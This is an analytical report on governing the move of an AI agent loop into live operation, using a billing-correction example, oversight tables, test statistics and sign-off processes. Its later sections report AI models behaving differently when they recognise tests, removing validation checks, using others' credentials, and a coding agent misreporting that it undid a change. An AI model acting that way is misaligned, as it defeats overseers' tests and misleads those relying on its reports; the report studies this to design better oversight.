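The study therefore describes agents whose teams had already removed much of the risk. It provides little evidence that a loop that starts itself 2,000 times a day and writes to a live database is safe. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and agent events, and their main results exclude teams that had abandoned their agents. The data is also about a year old, and teams may give newer models more freedom.

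### When the move adds little risk, and when waiting costs more

Some loops are hardly riskier in live operation than in development. Six of the 20 interviewed teams limit their agents to read-only access. In one case the agent investigates outages and writes bug reports, and engineers decide what to do. A wrong report wastes an engineer's time, much as it would in development. The risk stays low as long as the engineers check the reports and the agent can't send what it reads elsewhere. In the survey, 69% of deployed systems retrieve confidential data, which a read-only agent can still leak.

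Keeping an agent away from live systems has drawbacks too. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) followed Claude Code as it diagnosed database failures at a large technology company, whose security rules kept it from querying production directly. In all five incidents that depended on the timing of simultaneous operations, the agent lacked evidence it needed. In four of them it also reasoned wrongly, and only production evidence it could not obtain itself corrected the mistake. Engineers had to search the logs and run the queries by hand. Read-only access might have saved much of that work, but it would also have exposed live data to the agent.

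For the billing company, the harm from waiting depends on the clerks' error rate. If they make harmful errors in 1% of records, they produce 20 a day, and each day of delay leaves customers with 10 more wrong records than the loop would have caused. If their rate is 0.2%, they produce four a day, and switching to the loop would add six. The company can't tell which rate is right until it measures the clerks' work. Only 39% of those who answered Pan and colleagues' question had compared their agent with the people or software that did the job before.

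## How oversight changes after the move

In development, the developer who starts a run of the billing loop also follows it and checks the result. After the move, incoming records trigger the runs, and the operator does not watch them live. The operator sees a count of runs, an alert when a figure leaves its normal range, and the few runs that someone opens and reads.

Alerts cover only the faults that someone thought to measure. With an alert on the share of blocked runs, the operator would learn within minutes that the validation program had begun to reject everything. The alert would not go off if the loop gave customers discounts they never had, because those records pass validation. The developers probably know about this weakness, but the operator may not. When the developers hand over access, they therefore also have to explain which faults no alert covers, how to switch off the trigger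 and how to restore a record.

Individual users go through a smaller version of this change. According to *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)*, more experienced Claude Code users tend to stop reviewing each action, let the agent run and step in when needed. They also interrupt it more often than new users do, so they are still paying attention. But a developer has only a few sessions to watch, while the billing loop's operator would have to notice the few runs among 2,000 a day that need interrupting.

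### Four ways to oversee a live loop

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026) describes three common ways to involve a person: approval before consequential actions, review of results afterwards, and triggers that halt the agent when a risk signal appears. A company can also monitor the loop as a whole and keep a control that stops it. The table applies these arrangements to the billing loop.

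| Arrangement | What the person sees | How quickly they can act | What they can undo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before each action | Every proposed correction and the run so far | Before the loop writes anything | A refused correction needs no undoing; an approved mistake stands |
| Approval of selected actions | Only the corrections that a rule or classifier picks out | Before the selected corrections; the rest go ahead | As above for selected corrections; nothing for the rest |
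| Review afterwards | The full log and result of each run they open | Hours or days later | Whatever is still reversible, such as a record not yet invoiced |
| Monitoring with a stop control | Totals and alerts, rarely a single run | Minutes after an alert, if someone is on duty | Nothing already done; stopping only prevents further runs |

Only approval before each action gives a person the chance to catch every mistake before it reaches a customer, but that person has less information than a later reviewer. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) distinguishes a check before execution, which can use only the text so far and the proposed action, from a later assessment, which can use the completed log. For example, a clerk who approves one odd discount can't yet see that the loop will propose it for 200 other customers.

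People who receive many requests may also begin to approve them mechanically. Claude Code users reject 3% of requests to approve a single action but 39% of proposed plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Inattention may not explain the whole gap, since most single actions are probably harmless. Still, the gap supports the reasoning in Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* for a planning mode, in which the user can edit and approve the whole plan before the agent starts. A planning mode would help the billing company less, because its loop follows much the same short plan 2,000 times a day.

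Having people approve only selected actions saves time, but the selection can miss an action that needed review. The selection can use a fixed rule, such as sending every refund above $100 to a clerk, or a classifier. Claude Code's auto mode, now the default on several plans, uses a classifier to block actions it flags as irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the program returns to manual approval. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, the classifier blocked 89% of dangerous commands, far more than the human testers did. The other 11% would have run without review, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

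Reviewing afterwards works best while a mistake is still easy to reverse, which for the billing loop means before the invoice goes out. The company could guarantee time for review by waiting two days before invoicing corrected records, though it would then be paid slightly later.

The operator's response time limits how quickly a stop control can take effect. If records arrive evenly around the clock, a run starts every 43 seconds, so about 14 more runs begin if the operator takes ten minutes to respond to an alert. The company would probably combine a stop control with approval for large refunds and a daily sample of everything else.

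### What one reviewer can read

Suppose a reviewer takes two minutes to open a run, look up the customer's contract and compare the two. Reading all 2,000 daily runs would take about 67 hours. A reviewer with six working hours can read 180 runs, or 9%. The company would need 12 reviewers to read everything, and the loop might then save little of the clerks' time.

At the error rate assumed earlier, the loop makes ten harmful errors a day. A reviewer who checked a random 9% of the runs and spotted every harmful error in them would catch 0.9 a day on average, and none on about four days in ten.

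The quality of human review can matter as much as the amount. *READY or Not* (2026) tests rules that either accept an agent's result or send it to a person. When the assumed success rate of human review fell from 90% to 80%, the average share of cases sent to a person rose by 23 percentage points, to 76.3%. At 80%, 311 of the 496 rules sent every case to a person, so the agent was effectively not deployed.

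A company can do better than choosing runs for review at random. *EviSearch* (2026), a system that extracts data from clinical trials into tables, selects cells for review where its agents disagree. The selected 15.6% of cells contained 40% of the errors. Reviewing them raised accuracy from 91.70% to 95.22%, while reviewing the same share at random raised it only to 93.00%.

If a similar method worked as well on billing records, the reviewer's 180 runs would contain two or three of the day's ten errors instead of one. It might not work as well, because about 8% of the cells in that study were wrong, compared with 0.5% of the loop's runs. Even if it did, the reviewer would read nearly 80 runs for each error found, and it is hard to stay attentive for that long.

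Software can help with the choice by reading everything first. *Lightweight, Rubric-Guided Trajectory Evaluation for Production AI Agents* (2026) describes an agent that diagnoses cloud failures in hundreds of runs a day, each with several dozen steps. Small AI models can score all of these runs at an acceptable cost. But nobody has labelled the correct answer for each step, so the team hasn't measured how accurate the scores are in live use. The billing company would have the same problem, and a scoring model with the same error about a tariff as the loop would give the wrong corrections good scores.

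The company should therefore keep part of the reviewer's day for runs chosen at random. If the reviewer reads 120 flagged runs and 60 random ones a day, the flagged runs will probably yield more errors, but the random ones might reveal a fault that nobody thought to flag. The chance is small, since the random runs would contain a harmful error only about once every three days.

Any rule for choosing which runs to review also determines which runs nobody will read. If the reviewer opens only refunds above $50, the company accepts errors in smaller refunds, which may be the most common errors. The rule should be part of the decision to go live because it affects the residual risk the signer accepts. A reviewer facing 2,000 runs in the morning has to leave most of them unread, and can't hire colleagues or reduce the loop's volume. The signer can require more reviewers or a lower volume before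 the loop goes live.

The approval also has to cover growth in volume. At 4,000 runs a day, the same reviewer would read 4.5%, so the company would have halved the share of runs it reviews without changing anything in the loop. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), examines failures that include oversight becoming saturated before people can intervene. A simple precaution for the billing company would be to cap daily runs at the level the signer approved.

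### Capability and permission

Zheng, Dong and colleagues at ExxonMobil (2026) argue in *Separating Capability from Permission* that reducing oversight because an agent is good at its job confuses what the agent can do with what it may do. They compare an agent to an employee who could do a task alone but still needs approval for it. Their framework rates capability from C1 to C5 and permission from A1 to A5.

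| Level | Capability (C): what the agent can do | Permission (A): what the agent may do | The person's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called | Perform one bounded task when a person calls it | "Hands on": carries out the work, using the agent as a tool |
| 2 | Reason well enough to help with decisions | Recommend, without acting | "Instructions on": decides and acts |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person defined | Carry out multi-step tasks under supervision | "Eyes on": approves actions, or can reverse them or limit the harm |
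| 4 | Plan and complete an open-ended workflow from a goal | Carry out such workflows without approval of each step | "Mind on": sets goals and limits beforehand, handles exceptions |
| 5 | Run and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions within a policy | "Mind off": sets the policy |

The capability rating limits the agent's permission level, so an agent rated C3 may have at most A3. The company then assesses the risk and chooses a level within that limit. If the risk is unacceptable even at A1, the team has to redesign the application.

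For example, one of ExxonMobil's own systems looks after a data platform that receives sensor readings from drilling. When asked to "find and fix data gaps", it locates the missing data, reads the logs to find the cause and starts a repair job. It can run the whole workflow, which makes it C4, but the company allows it only A3. An unsupervised repair job could corrupt the data that later systems use, lower data quality without anyone noticing, or waste computing time, so a person approves consequential actions and watches the outcomes.

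Zheng and colleagues consider A3 acceptable because people can check the agent's output against the true data, its chains of reasoning are short, and repairs are reversible. The danger of unnoticed corruption somewhat weakens the last reason, because a repair is reversible in practice only if somebody notices the error while the company can still restore the earlier data. The case for A3 therefore depends on how well the supervisor checks.

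The reasons apply only partly to a less reversible task. Suppose the billing loop also paid refunds into customers' bank accounts. A clerk could still check each refund against the contract, but the company might never recover a mistaken payment. The company could keep A3 if a person approved each refund first. At two minutes each, one reviewer could approve 180 a day. Above that number, the company would have to hire more reviewers or lower the permission to A2.

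Decisions are even harder to reverse in ExxonMobil's second example, a system that advises engineers in oil and gas fields, who have about 20,000 reports a year to review. The engineers can't check its conclusions against an independent source of truth or undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down the well. ExxonMobil rates the system C3 and limits it to advice, at A2. Since checking and reversal are both impossible here, the example doesn't settle cases like the refunds, where a person can check an action but not reverse it. The definition of A4 allows irreversible actions without approval of each step, so irreversibility alone doesn't determine the level, and the company sets it through its own risk assessment.

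The paper shows that a large company can apply the distinction. It gives no failure counts for either system, so it doesn't show that lower permission prevented any data corruption.

The review calculation also raises a problem for the framework. The billing loop seems to fit A3, because a clerk can reverse a correction until the invoice goes out. But if nobody reads 91% of its runs, the company is operating the loop much as it would at A4. If the company had rated the loop C3, it would then be giving the loop more freedom than its own ceiling allows.

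### Oversight before the agent acts

If people can read only a fraction of the runs, they have to do more of the oversight before the runs begin. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) make a philosophical case for this in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*. Intervening in every action removes the autonomy that made the agent worth using, and people who review overall patterns find some harms only after they have built up.

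One example is an agent that handles correspondence for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a slot that is already taken. Over a week, however, it disproportionately turns down students who want supervision, a result the head of the group would reject.

The paper draws on Sheridan's theory of supervisory control, in which the supervisor of an automated system has five functions: planning the task, teaching it to the machine, monitoring, intervening and learning from the result. Monitoring becomes harder as automation grows, so the supervisor has to do more of the work before the run, in planning and teaching, and after it, in learning.

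Baum and colleagues call the product of the earlier work a "normative agenda". It sets out the agent's purposes, the limits on what it may do, the considerations that apply where rules don't settle a case, and the conditions under which it must hand control to a person. The billing loop's purpose would be to produce a correct bill, not just a record that passes validation. A limit could forbid any discount missing from the customer's contract. The agenda might also require the loop to avoid resolving doubtful cases at the customer's expense and to pass any unfamiliar tariff to a clerk. Technical controls must make the loop follow the agenda, and the responsible person revises it after inspecting what the loop did.

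The strongest objection is that people cannot write rules for problems they do not foresee. The billing company would write a rule about discounts because somebody has already thought of wrong discounts, but the head of the research group didn't think to protect supervision meetings until she saw the pattern.

Baum and colleagues accept that no agenda can be complete. They ask people to write down what they can articulate now, in a form they can revise, and to include triggers for novelty and uncertainty. They also hold that the responsible person must explain harm within her role, though she may not deserve blame for it. She owes this explanation even if nobody could have foreseen the particular harm, because she could have taken precautions earlier against harm of that type.

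This reply is convincing for recurring harms that people can repair, but a revision prompted by a harm comes too late for the first person affected. Inspection also requires somebody to read the runs, so it faces the same 9% limit. Answerability means an overcharged customer knows who owes them an explanation, but it doesn't prevent the overcharge.

A better answer to the objection may be that some limits work even when nobody has foreseen the cause of a failure. A daily cap on the total credit the loop may grant limits the loss from a misread tariff, a hostile note or a bug that nobody has imagined. But someone still has to choose what to cap, and a credit cap would not stop the loop from sending one customer's details to another.

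Baum and colleagues also acknowledge that a documented agenda can create an illusion of control, and that luck partly determines whether it covers the cases that arise. They doubt that current agent systems meet the technical conditions for their proposal, and would defer high-risk uses that need this kind of oversight until those conditions are met. Their account covers a single person supervising agents, so it doesn't settle who would be accountable at a company where developers write the agenda, an operator inspects the runs and a manager approves the loop.

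The objection matters most to the billing company where one unforeseen action could do lasting harm. Revising the agenda afterwards would not repair that harm, so the company would have to require approval before each such action or withhold the permission altogether.

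## What evidence can show before the decision

A signer who has to set a loop's permissions in advance needs to know how often it will go wrong, and most of the evidence available before the move comes from tests. Suppose a developer compares each result from 600 test runs of the billing loop with the clerk's correction and finds no harmful errors. A loop that would harm ten customers a day in live operation could also have produced that result.

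### What a clean record proves

If a loop fails at a rate p, one run succeeds with probability 1 − p, and n independent runs all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean record would occur only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so for small p the solution is approximately

p = 3/n

If a loop completes 600 test runs without a harmful error, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is about 0.5%, or ten harmful errors a day at 2,000 runs a day. The true rate may be much lower, but the test can't establish that. A loop that makes a harmful error in 0.1% of runs, or two a day, has a 55% chance of completing 600 runs without one.

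| Clean runs | Upper bound on the failure rate | Errors a day this allows at 2,000 runs | Days needed at 40 test runs a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 100 | 1.5 |
| 600 | 0.5% | 10 | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2 | 75 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.2 | 750 |

At the developers' present pace, 30,000 runs would take about two years. They could go faster by having a program compare the loop's output with the clerks' corrections, since the clerks produce 2,000 of those a day. But if the clerks get 0.2% of records wrong, their answers would be wrong in 60 of the 30,000 test cases, and somebody would have to examine each mismatch to find out whether the loop or the clerk was right.

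A single failure in 600 runs raises the upper bound on the failure rate to about 0.8%. If the developers then fix the fault and rerun the same 600 records, a result with no failures may understate the failure rate, because they have just adapted the loop to those records. They need to test the fixed loop on new records.

### Two assumptions behind the bound

The formula assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the developers reached 600 runs by running 60 old records ten times each. If the loop nearly always treats a given record the same way, they have evidence from only 60 cases, and the bound is closer to 5%. The testing procedure in *READY or Not* therefore does not count repeated runs of a case as new cases. It also keeps related cases, such as several from one customer, grouped together in the calculation.

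The formula also assumes that the test cases come from the same mix as the live ones. If none of the 600 old records involve the company's new tariff, the clean result can't rule out a misreading of that tariff, which would cause 200 errors a day, 20 times the number that the bound seemed to allow.

Test results can depend heavily on the choice of cases. *VeriWeave Govern* (Mohsenzadegan, Tavakkoli and Kyamakya, 2026) presents a program that decides whether an agent's proposed action may go ahead, must wait for a person or is forbidden. The program was right on 98.9% of 60,000 synthetic cases, whose answers came from rules much like its own. It was right on only 80% of 150 invented cases based on EU and Austrian law, for which two people supplied the answers. All 30 errors sent a permissible action to a person unnecessarily, so they were not dangerous, but more synthetic cases of the same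 kind would not have revealed them.

No widely accepted standard defines when a set of agent tests is broad enough. According to Huo and colleagues, practitioners rely on project-specific judgements, such as which unusual cases to include and how many failures to tolerate. A signer who hears that a loop passed all its tests should therefore ask where the test cases came from.

### A gate with three outcomes

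*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes a gate that turns test results into a decision. The team chooses the success rate it requires and runs the agent several times on each test scenario. Software then calculates a 95% confidence interval, a range of success rates compatible with the results. The agent passes the scenario if the whole interval is at or above the required rate, and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise, the result is inconclusive.

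Suppose the team requires 85% and the agent succeeds in 90% of its runs. After 50 runs, the interval extends from about 79% to 96%, so the result is inconclusive. It is still inconclusive after 100 runs, but after 200 the lower end is just above 85% and the agent passes.

The gate also measures coverage, meaning how much of the agent the tests have exercised. It scores the share of tools used, the decision paths taken, the variety of states reached, the extreme input values tried and the models tested. The total is the geometric mean of the five scores, so a zero on any one makes the total zero.

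The gate deploys the agent if every scenario passes and coverage reaches a set minimum, and blocks it if any scenario fails. If no scenario fails but at least one is inconclusive or coverage is too low, it refers the decision to a person.

An inconclusive result means the team has too little evidence, but an automatic block would treat it as evidence of a fault. Bhardwaj expects that teams may prefer to accept some inconclusive results under human oversight, because blocking them all could stop every deployment. More runs could settle the question, but Bhardwaj estimates that a complex run on a leading model costs $5–15, so 100 runs of each of 50 scenarios would cost $25,000–75,000. A person can weigh that cost against facts that the interval leaves out, such as whether the agent's errors are reversible.

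Bhardwaj's interval is somewhat stricter than the 3/n bound, and a loop would need about 765 clean runs to pass at a required success rate of 99.5%. The billing loop has 600, so its case would probably go to a person for a decision.

The gate has some weaknesses for a first move into live operation. Bhardwaj designed it mainly to detect whether a changed agent has become worse than the previous version, and a new loop has no previous live version. The gate's coverage score concerns the agent's parts more than the variety of cases, so tests could use every tool the billing loop has without including the new tariff. The referral to a person can also easily be missed, because the gate passes its decision to the company's release software as a numerical code. If a team configures the code for manual review as only a warning, the release might continue before anyone has looked at the result.

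### Testing the agent together with its reviewers

Bhardwaj's gate tests the agent alone, but a company usually deploys an agent along with people who check some of its work. *READY or Not*, by researchers at Scale AI and two universities, tests the combination. The procedure, called READY, has four steps:

1. Define the workflow and what counts as success, then run the agent on representative cases.
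2. Using some of the cases, find the cheapest oversight rule that meets the required reliability.
3. Freeze the rule.
4. Apply it to held-out cases, which played no part in choosing it. The rule qualifies only if the lower confidence bound on reliability meets the requirement.

The researchers tried the procedure on one workflow, auditing hospital records. For example, an agent might have to determine whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. It searches the patient's record, applies the clinical standard and answers yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous, then gives a confidence level. They ran 16 agent systems on 750 cases each, using 375 to choose the rule and holding out the other 375.

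The oversight rule was a confidence threshold. The company accepts an answer above the threshold unread and sends any other answer to a clinician. The reliability of the whole arrangement is then

reliability = share accepted × success rate of accepted answers + share reviewed × success rate of review

With Claude Sonnet 5, the chosen rule accepted 70.4% of the held-out answers, of which about 84% were right, and sent the other 29.6% to review. The researchers assumed that review succeeds 90% of the time. Overall accuracy would then be 0.704 × 0.84 + 0.296 × 0.90, or about 86%, which is 10 points above the required 76%. The table shows five of the 16 systems. Its accuracy figures come from the first half of the cases, and its other figures come from the held-out half.

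| System | Accuracy without review | Share sent to review | Estimated reliability | Lower bound | Qualified at 76%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 75.7% | 21.3% | 84.3% | 81.1% | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 72.5% | 29.6% | 85.6% | 82.6% | Yes |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.8% | 39.2% | 82.8% | 79.7% | Yes |
| GLM-5.2 | 75.7% | 10.9% | 76.2% | 72.5% | No |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9% | 100% | 90.0% | 90.0% | Only with every case reviewed |

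Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4 were almost equally accurate on their own, but GPT-5.4 needed a third more review because its confidence predicted its mistakes less reliably. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave only five different confidence values, and no threshold short of full review met the requirement.

GLM-5.2 needed the least review, but the lower bound on its reliability shows that the held-out cases don't support approving it. A company that looked only at the estimate, which was just above 76%, would have approved it. A rule that looks best on the cases used to choose it does so partly by luck, so the researchers required five extra percentage points of reliability when they chose each rule. Across all the reliability targets they tried, 95% of the rules qualified with this margin, compared with 46% without it.

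Nobody carried out the human reviews in this study, so every result depends on the assumption that review succeeds 90% of the time. The researchers also calculated the lowest success rate at which each system would still qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 89% for GPT-5.6-Luna. A company could measure its own reviewers' success rate and compare it with these minimums.

The requirement of 76% is also far too low for billing. Even with its qualified rule, Sonnet 5 gave a wrong answer that nobody would have read in about 11% of all cases. At a requirement of 99.5%, the 375 held-out cases would be too few even if every one succeeded, because the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.8% (3/375). The billing company could copy the method, but it would need more cases and a way to identify the loop's doubtful corrections. The loop's confidence may not be a reliable sign, since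 it may be high even when the loop misreads a tariff.

Held-out cases lose their value once the team adjusts a rule in response to them, so READY then requires new ones. A material change to the agent, its tools or the mix of cases requires new runs. If only the cost of review changes, the team can recalculate from saved runs, because the clinician reviews the work after the agent has finished. If a person approves actions during a run, each answer affects what the agent does next, so the team has to run or simulate every rule it wants to compare.

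### From observation to full operation

Tests on saved cases can't show how a loop will handle future cases or what effects its actions will have. To learn that, a company has to expose the loop to live work in stages. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues propose four stages for introducing a governing layer, such as their own program that permits or stops an agent's actions: observe, shadow, selective enforcement and broad enforcement. They have not tested this sequence.

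The origin of the stages matters because the first two keep the governing layer from intervening while the agent acts. In the observation stage the layer logs the agent's actions, and in the shadow stage it also identifies which ones it would have stopped. A company that copied these stages exactly would let its loop change customers' bills from the first day, with the new control unable to stop it. To introduce a loop, the company has to hold back the loop's actions instead.

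| Stage, adapted to the billing loop | What happens | What it newly reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Clerks correct the records, and the company logs each case and correction | The real mix of cases, and how often clerks are wrong |
| Shadow running | The loop proposes a correction for each live record, and a program compares it with the clerk's | How the loop handles cases that nobody selected |
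| Limited rollout | The loop corrects a small share of live records | What its corrections do to invoices and customers, and whether staff can reverse them |
| Full operation | The loop corrects every rejected record | How reviewers cope with the volume, and which faults are too rare to have appeared before |

Shadow running produces the most evidence for the least risk. At 2,000 records a day, the company would collect 30,000 comparisons in 15 days, covering current tariffs and current hostile notes. If the loop and the clerks disagreed on 2% of records, a reviewer would have 40 disagreements to read each day, which would take 80 minutes at two minutes each. The reviewer would miss cases where the loop and a clerk made the same mistake.

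A shadow loop does not encounter the real results of its actions. The billing loop's second attempt at a record depends on the error message from the first, and in shadow running that message comes from a copy of the validation program, so the evidence about later attempts is only as good as the copy. An earlier experiment in spaceflight had a similar limit. *Toward Trusted Onboard Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Whitney and Melville, 2025) describes running a trained agent on a small satellite without authority to send commands, so that people could compare its choices with the satellite's actual behaviour. The comparison could show where the agent would have acted differently, but not whether the satellite would have been better off. The paper leaves the next stages, in which people would first approve each command and later only types of command, to future work.

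A limited rollout shows the consequences missing from earlier evidence, but it covers few cases. At a 1% rollout, the billing loop corrects 20 records a day and needs a month to reach 600. If 0.5% of its corrections were harmful, there would still be about an even chance of seeing no harmful corrections in the first week, so a clean week is weak evidence that the loop is safe. The rollout is more useful for checking that a correction reaches the invoice properly and that a clerk can reverse it. It should last until the affected customers have received a bill.

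The company also has to choose which 1% to use. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues would begin with well-understood types of action, which limits the harm but gives little evidence about the other types. A random 1% would represent the whole workload, including the difficult records. The billing company could start with a few simple error codes and move to a random sample before extending the loop to everything.

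Full operation is the first real test of the reviewers. Mohsenzadegan and colleagues warn that teams may bypass the gate if it sends too many harmless cases to people. They would widen enforcement only once the team understands the review load and how it will handle incidents. If the company expanded the billing loop in several steps between 1% and 100%, it could see the queue grow before it became unmanageable.

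### Models that recognise a test

All this evidence relies on the model behaving the same way in tests as it will in live operation. AI models increasingly recognise tests, and some then behave differently.

In a study published in November 2026, OpenAI researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen gave six models a safety test of whether they respect warnings, and compared the results with similar situations in anonymised records of real Codex use. In their written reasoning, the models mentioned being evaluated in 57.0–83.7% of test cases, depending on the model, and in 4.6–23.5% of real ones (summarised in Infobae, *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan*, 2026).

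All six models did worse in the test than in real use, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The researchers attribute this mainly to what the models thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick. The researchers caution that they could match test cases to real cases only roughly, and that six models are a small sample.

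Tests can also make a model look safer than it is. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes giving Anthropic's Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a forbidden shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% with a line added at the start stating that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made little difference for the previous version, Fable 5.1, with rates of 57% and 53%. This was a few days' work on a single artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a team that tested Fable 5.2 in an obvious test environment could underestimate how often it takes shortcuts by a factor of about five.

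Anthropic's own measurements also point to growing awareness of being tested. Anthropic examined the internal activity of Mythos 5.2 during automated behaviour audits. In 43% of the transcripts, it found signs that the model treated the situation as a test and let this influence a real choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 with more permissive safeguards, according to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. The figures come from the model's system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, as quoted by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. In that post, cheema objects that Anthropic hardly estimates how much the awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction. Without such an estimate, a signer knows that the audit results may be distorted but can't correct for it.

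Neo Research found that the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, like some American models, can tell when someone is evaluating them (reported in Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

Extra test runs don't solve this problem. If the billing loop can tell that its records are old copies, 30,000 clean runs only show that it rarely fails on records it recognises as copies. Shadow running gives the model fewer clues because the records are real, but it doesn't remove them all, since the loop still relies on a copied validation program. According to Infobae, OpenAI warns that models can notice inconsistent tool responses even in simulations built from real conversations. A test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, so a company that replaces its model can't assume its old environment still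 works.

The company can at least run the same cases with and without a line announcing a test, as peralice did, and compare the results. A large difference would be a strong reason to distrust the test record, but a small one would be weaker evidence in its favour, since the model may have recognised the test in both versions.

The billing loop's ability to recognize a test probably matters less for ordinary mistakes, such as misreading a tariff, than for shortcuts. OpenAI's audits found models that removed validation checks blocking their progress and models that used other people's credentials. The billing loop could take a similar shortcut by entering any discount that makes a record pass. It might avoid doing this in a test but do it in live operation, so the daily check of corrections against customers' contracts should begin on the first day of the rollout, even if testing found no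 problems.

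## How a process brings the decision to a named person for sign-off

The billing company could finish all its tests and still put the loop into live operation without anyone deciding to. A developer who can issue production credentials might give the loop one on a Friday afternoon, just to see how it copes with real records. To prevent this, the company needs a process that detects the attempt, blocks it and puts it before someone who may refuse. The process has seven steps:

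1. Detect a proposed crossing from a change that software can observe.
2. Refuse it by default.
3. Assemble the evidence.
4. Route the evidence to the signer.
5. Record the approval and its limits, or the refusal.
6. Enforce the limits technically.
7. Reopen the decision when the approval expires, an incident occurs or something material changes.

Nobody appears to have tested the whole sequence, but researchers have proposed most of its parts and built some of them.

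### Detecting the move and refusing by default

Most of what a loop needs before it can affect anyone outside the team is recorded somewhere. The company's identity system issues production credentials, its scheduler lists the jobs that start automatically, a configuration file lists the loop's tools, and the database stores what each account can read or change. Each of these systems can open a request for sign-off whenever someone tries to give an agent a production credential, a schedule, a new tool or wider data access.

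The list should also include the loop's instructions. Arora, Vogelsang and Sharma (2026), in *Specifying the Delegated-Autonomy Boundary*, complain that teams bury decisions about an agent's authority in prompts, tool descriptions and runtime settings. Someone could instruct the billing loop to start correcting discounts by adding one sentence to its prompt, without changing any credential or schedule.

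Many detected changes will not matter. Shajari (2026), in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, distinguishes changes that could affect what an agent may do from the smaller number that are found to do so on re-evaluation. If the new schedule belongs to a loop that only sends its own developers a weekly report, someone can clear the request in a minute.

A request must stay denied until the signer explicitly approves it, even when the checking software is broken. *NovaFabric* (2026), a tool that records what agents do, relies on a separate policy program to decide which requests to allow. If that program is missing, the tool issues a warning and allows everything except promotion into production by a single person. This exception is deliberate, because an "allow" from a missing checker isn't an explicit approval. The billing company could test its own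 gate by switching off the policy program and requesting a production credential.

Some gates let an agent go live without anyone signing off. The gate in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) deploys an agent automatically if it passes at least 95% of its simulated tests, requires an authorised person's approval if it passes 80–95%, and blocks it below that. For the billing loop, a 95% pass rate could mean 100 wrong records a day. The gate also doesn't operate in staging, which would be a problem at a company whose staging system shares a database with production.

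Mohsenzadegan and colleagues' program can hold a high-impact action for human review even when all the required documents are in order, and it sends any action it doesn't recognise to a person. This seems the better rule for a first move into live operation. Complete documents can show that the team did its work, but someone still has to decide whether the company should accept the remaining risk.

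### Two documents that state what the company delegates

Arora and colleagues propose two documents that could form the core of the signer's file. A team completes the first, the Agency Justification Record, before it chooses a design, to show that it needs an agent at all. A task is a strong candidate if it meets most of six criteria:

1. Nobody can reliably fix the number or order of steps in advance.
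2. The work depends on free text or ambiguous information that defeats simple rules.
3. The task requires actions in other systems.
4. The agent or a supervisor can detect poor progress before harm occurs.
5. The team can limit the harm, for example through reversible actions or approvals.
6. The agent should beat the existing method by a margin that the team states beforehand.

The team can't check the last criterion until it has built the agent, but writing the threshold down early makes it harder to declare success regardless of the result. In one worked example, a hospital agent that coordinates patient discharges must reduce delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. That agent meets all six criteria. A proposed code-review agent fails four, so it is recorded as rejected in favour of a simpler program that prompts a model.

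Some findings rule out an agent no matter how many criteria it meets. These include a fixed workflow that already performs adequately, outcomes that nobody can verify, and irreversible or high-stakes actions. Taken literally, the last would also exclude the hospital agent, whose mistakes could injure patients. It is presumably allowed because clinicians, not the agent, sign the discharge orders.

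The second document, the Agentic Delegation Policy, sets out the terms if the team goes ahead. It covers purpose, authority, information and memory, coordination, assurance and evolution. It divides authority into three tiers: what the agent may do alone, what it may only propose, and what it may never do. The hospital agent may read charts and compare medication lists on its own, may draft discharge instructions for a clinician, and may never sign a discharge order.

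The policy must also specify when the agent stops. The hospital agent stops if chart data is still missing after two hours. Under "evolution", a new model requires new tests of the boundaries between tiers and the conditions for handing over to a person, as well as the usual accuracy tests.

Arora and colleagues took advice from two experienced practitioners on the documents but haven't yet tried them on a real project. They also leave accountability to the organisation, so a company could fill in the whole policy without anyone accepting the risk.

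### Evidence that an agent collects about itself

Agents are good at collecting files, so a busy team will be tempted to let one prepare the case for its own approval. In *Agentic Software Engineering*, Hassan, Li and colleagues (2025) propose a similar process for code merges. The agent submits a "Merge-Readiness Pack" with evidence that its work is complete, tested and fit to merge, and a person responds with a recorded resolution linked to that pack. Explicit rules also require the agent to consult a person when, for instance, checks fail repeatedly or it has used up its budget.

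A person still decides, but the agent influences what that person sees and can mislead them without intending to. It might describe a failed test as a minor issue, leave out a crashed run, or report something that never happened, like the coding agent that wrongly claimed to have undone its change to a live web service.

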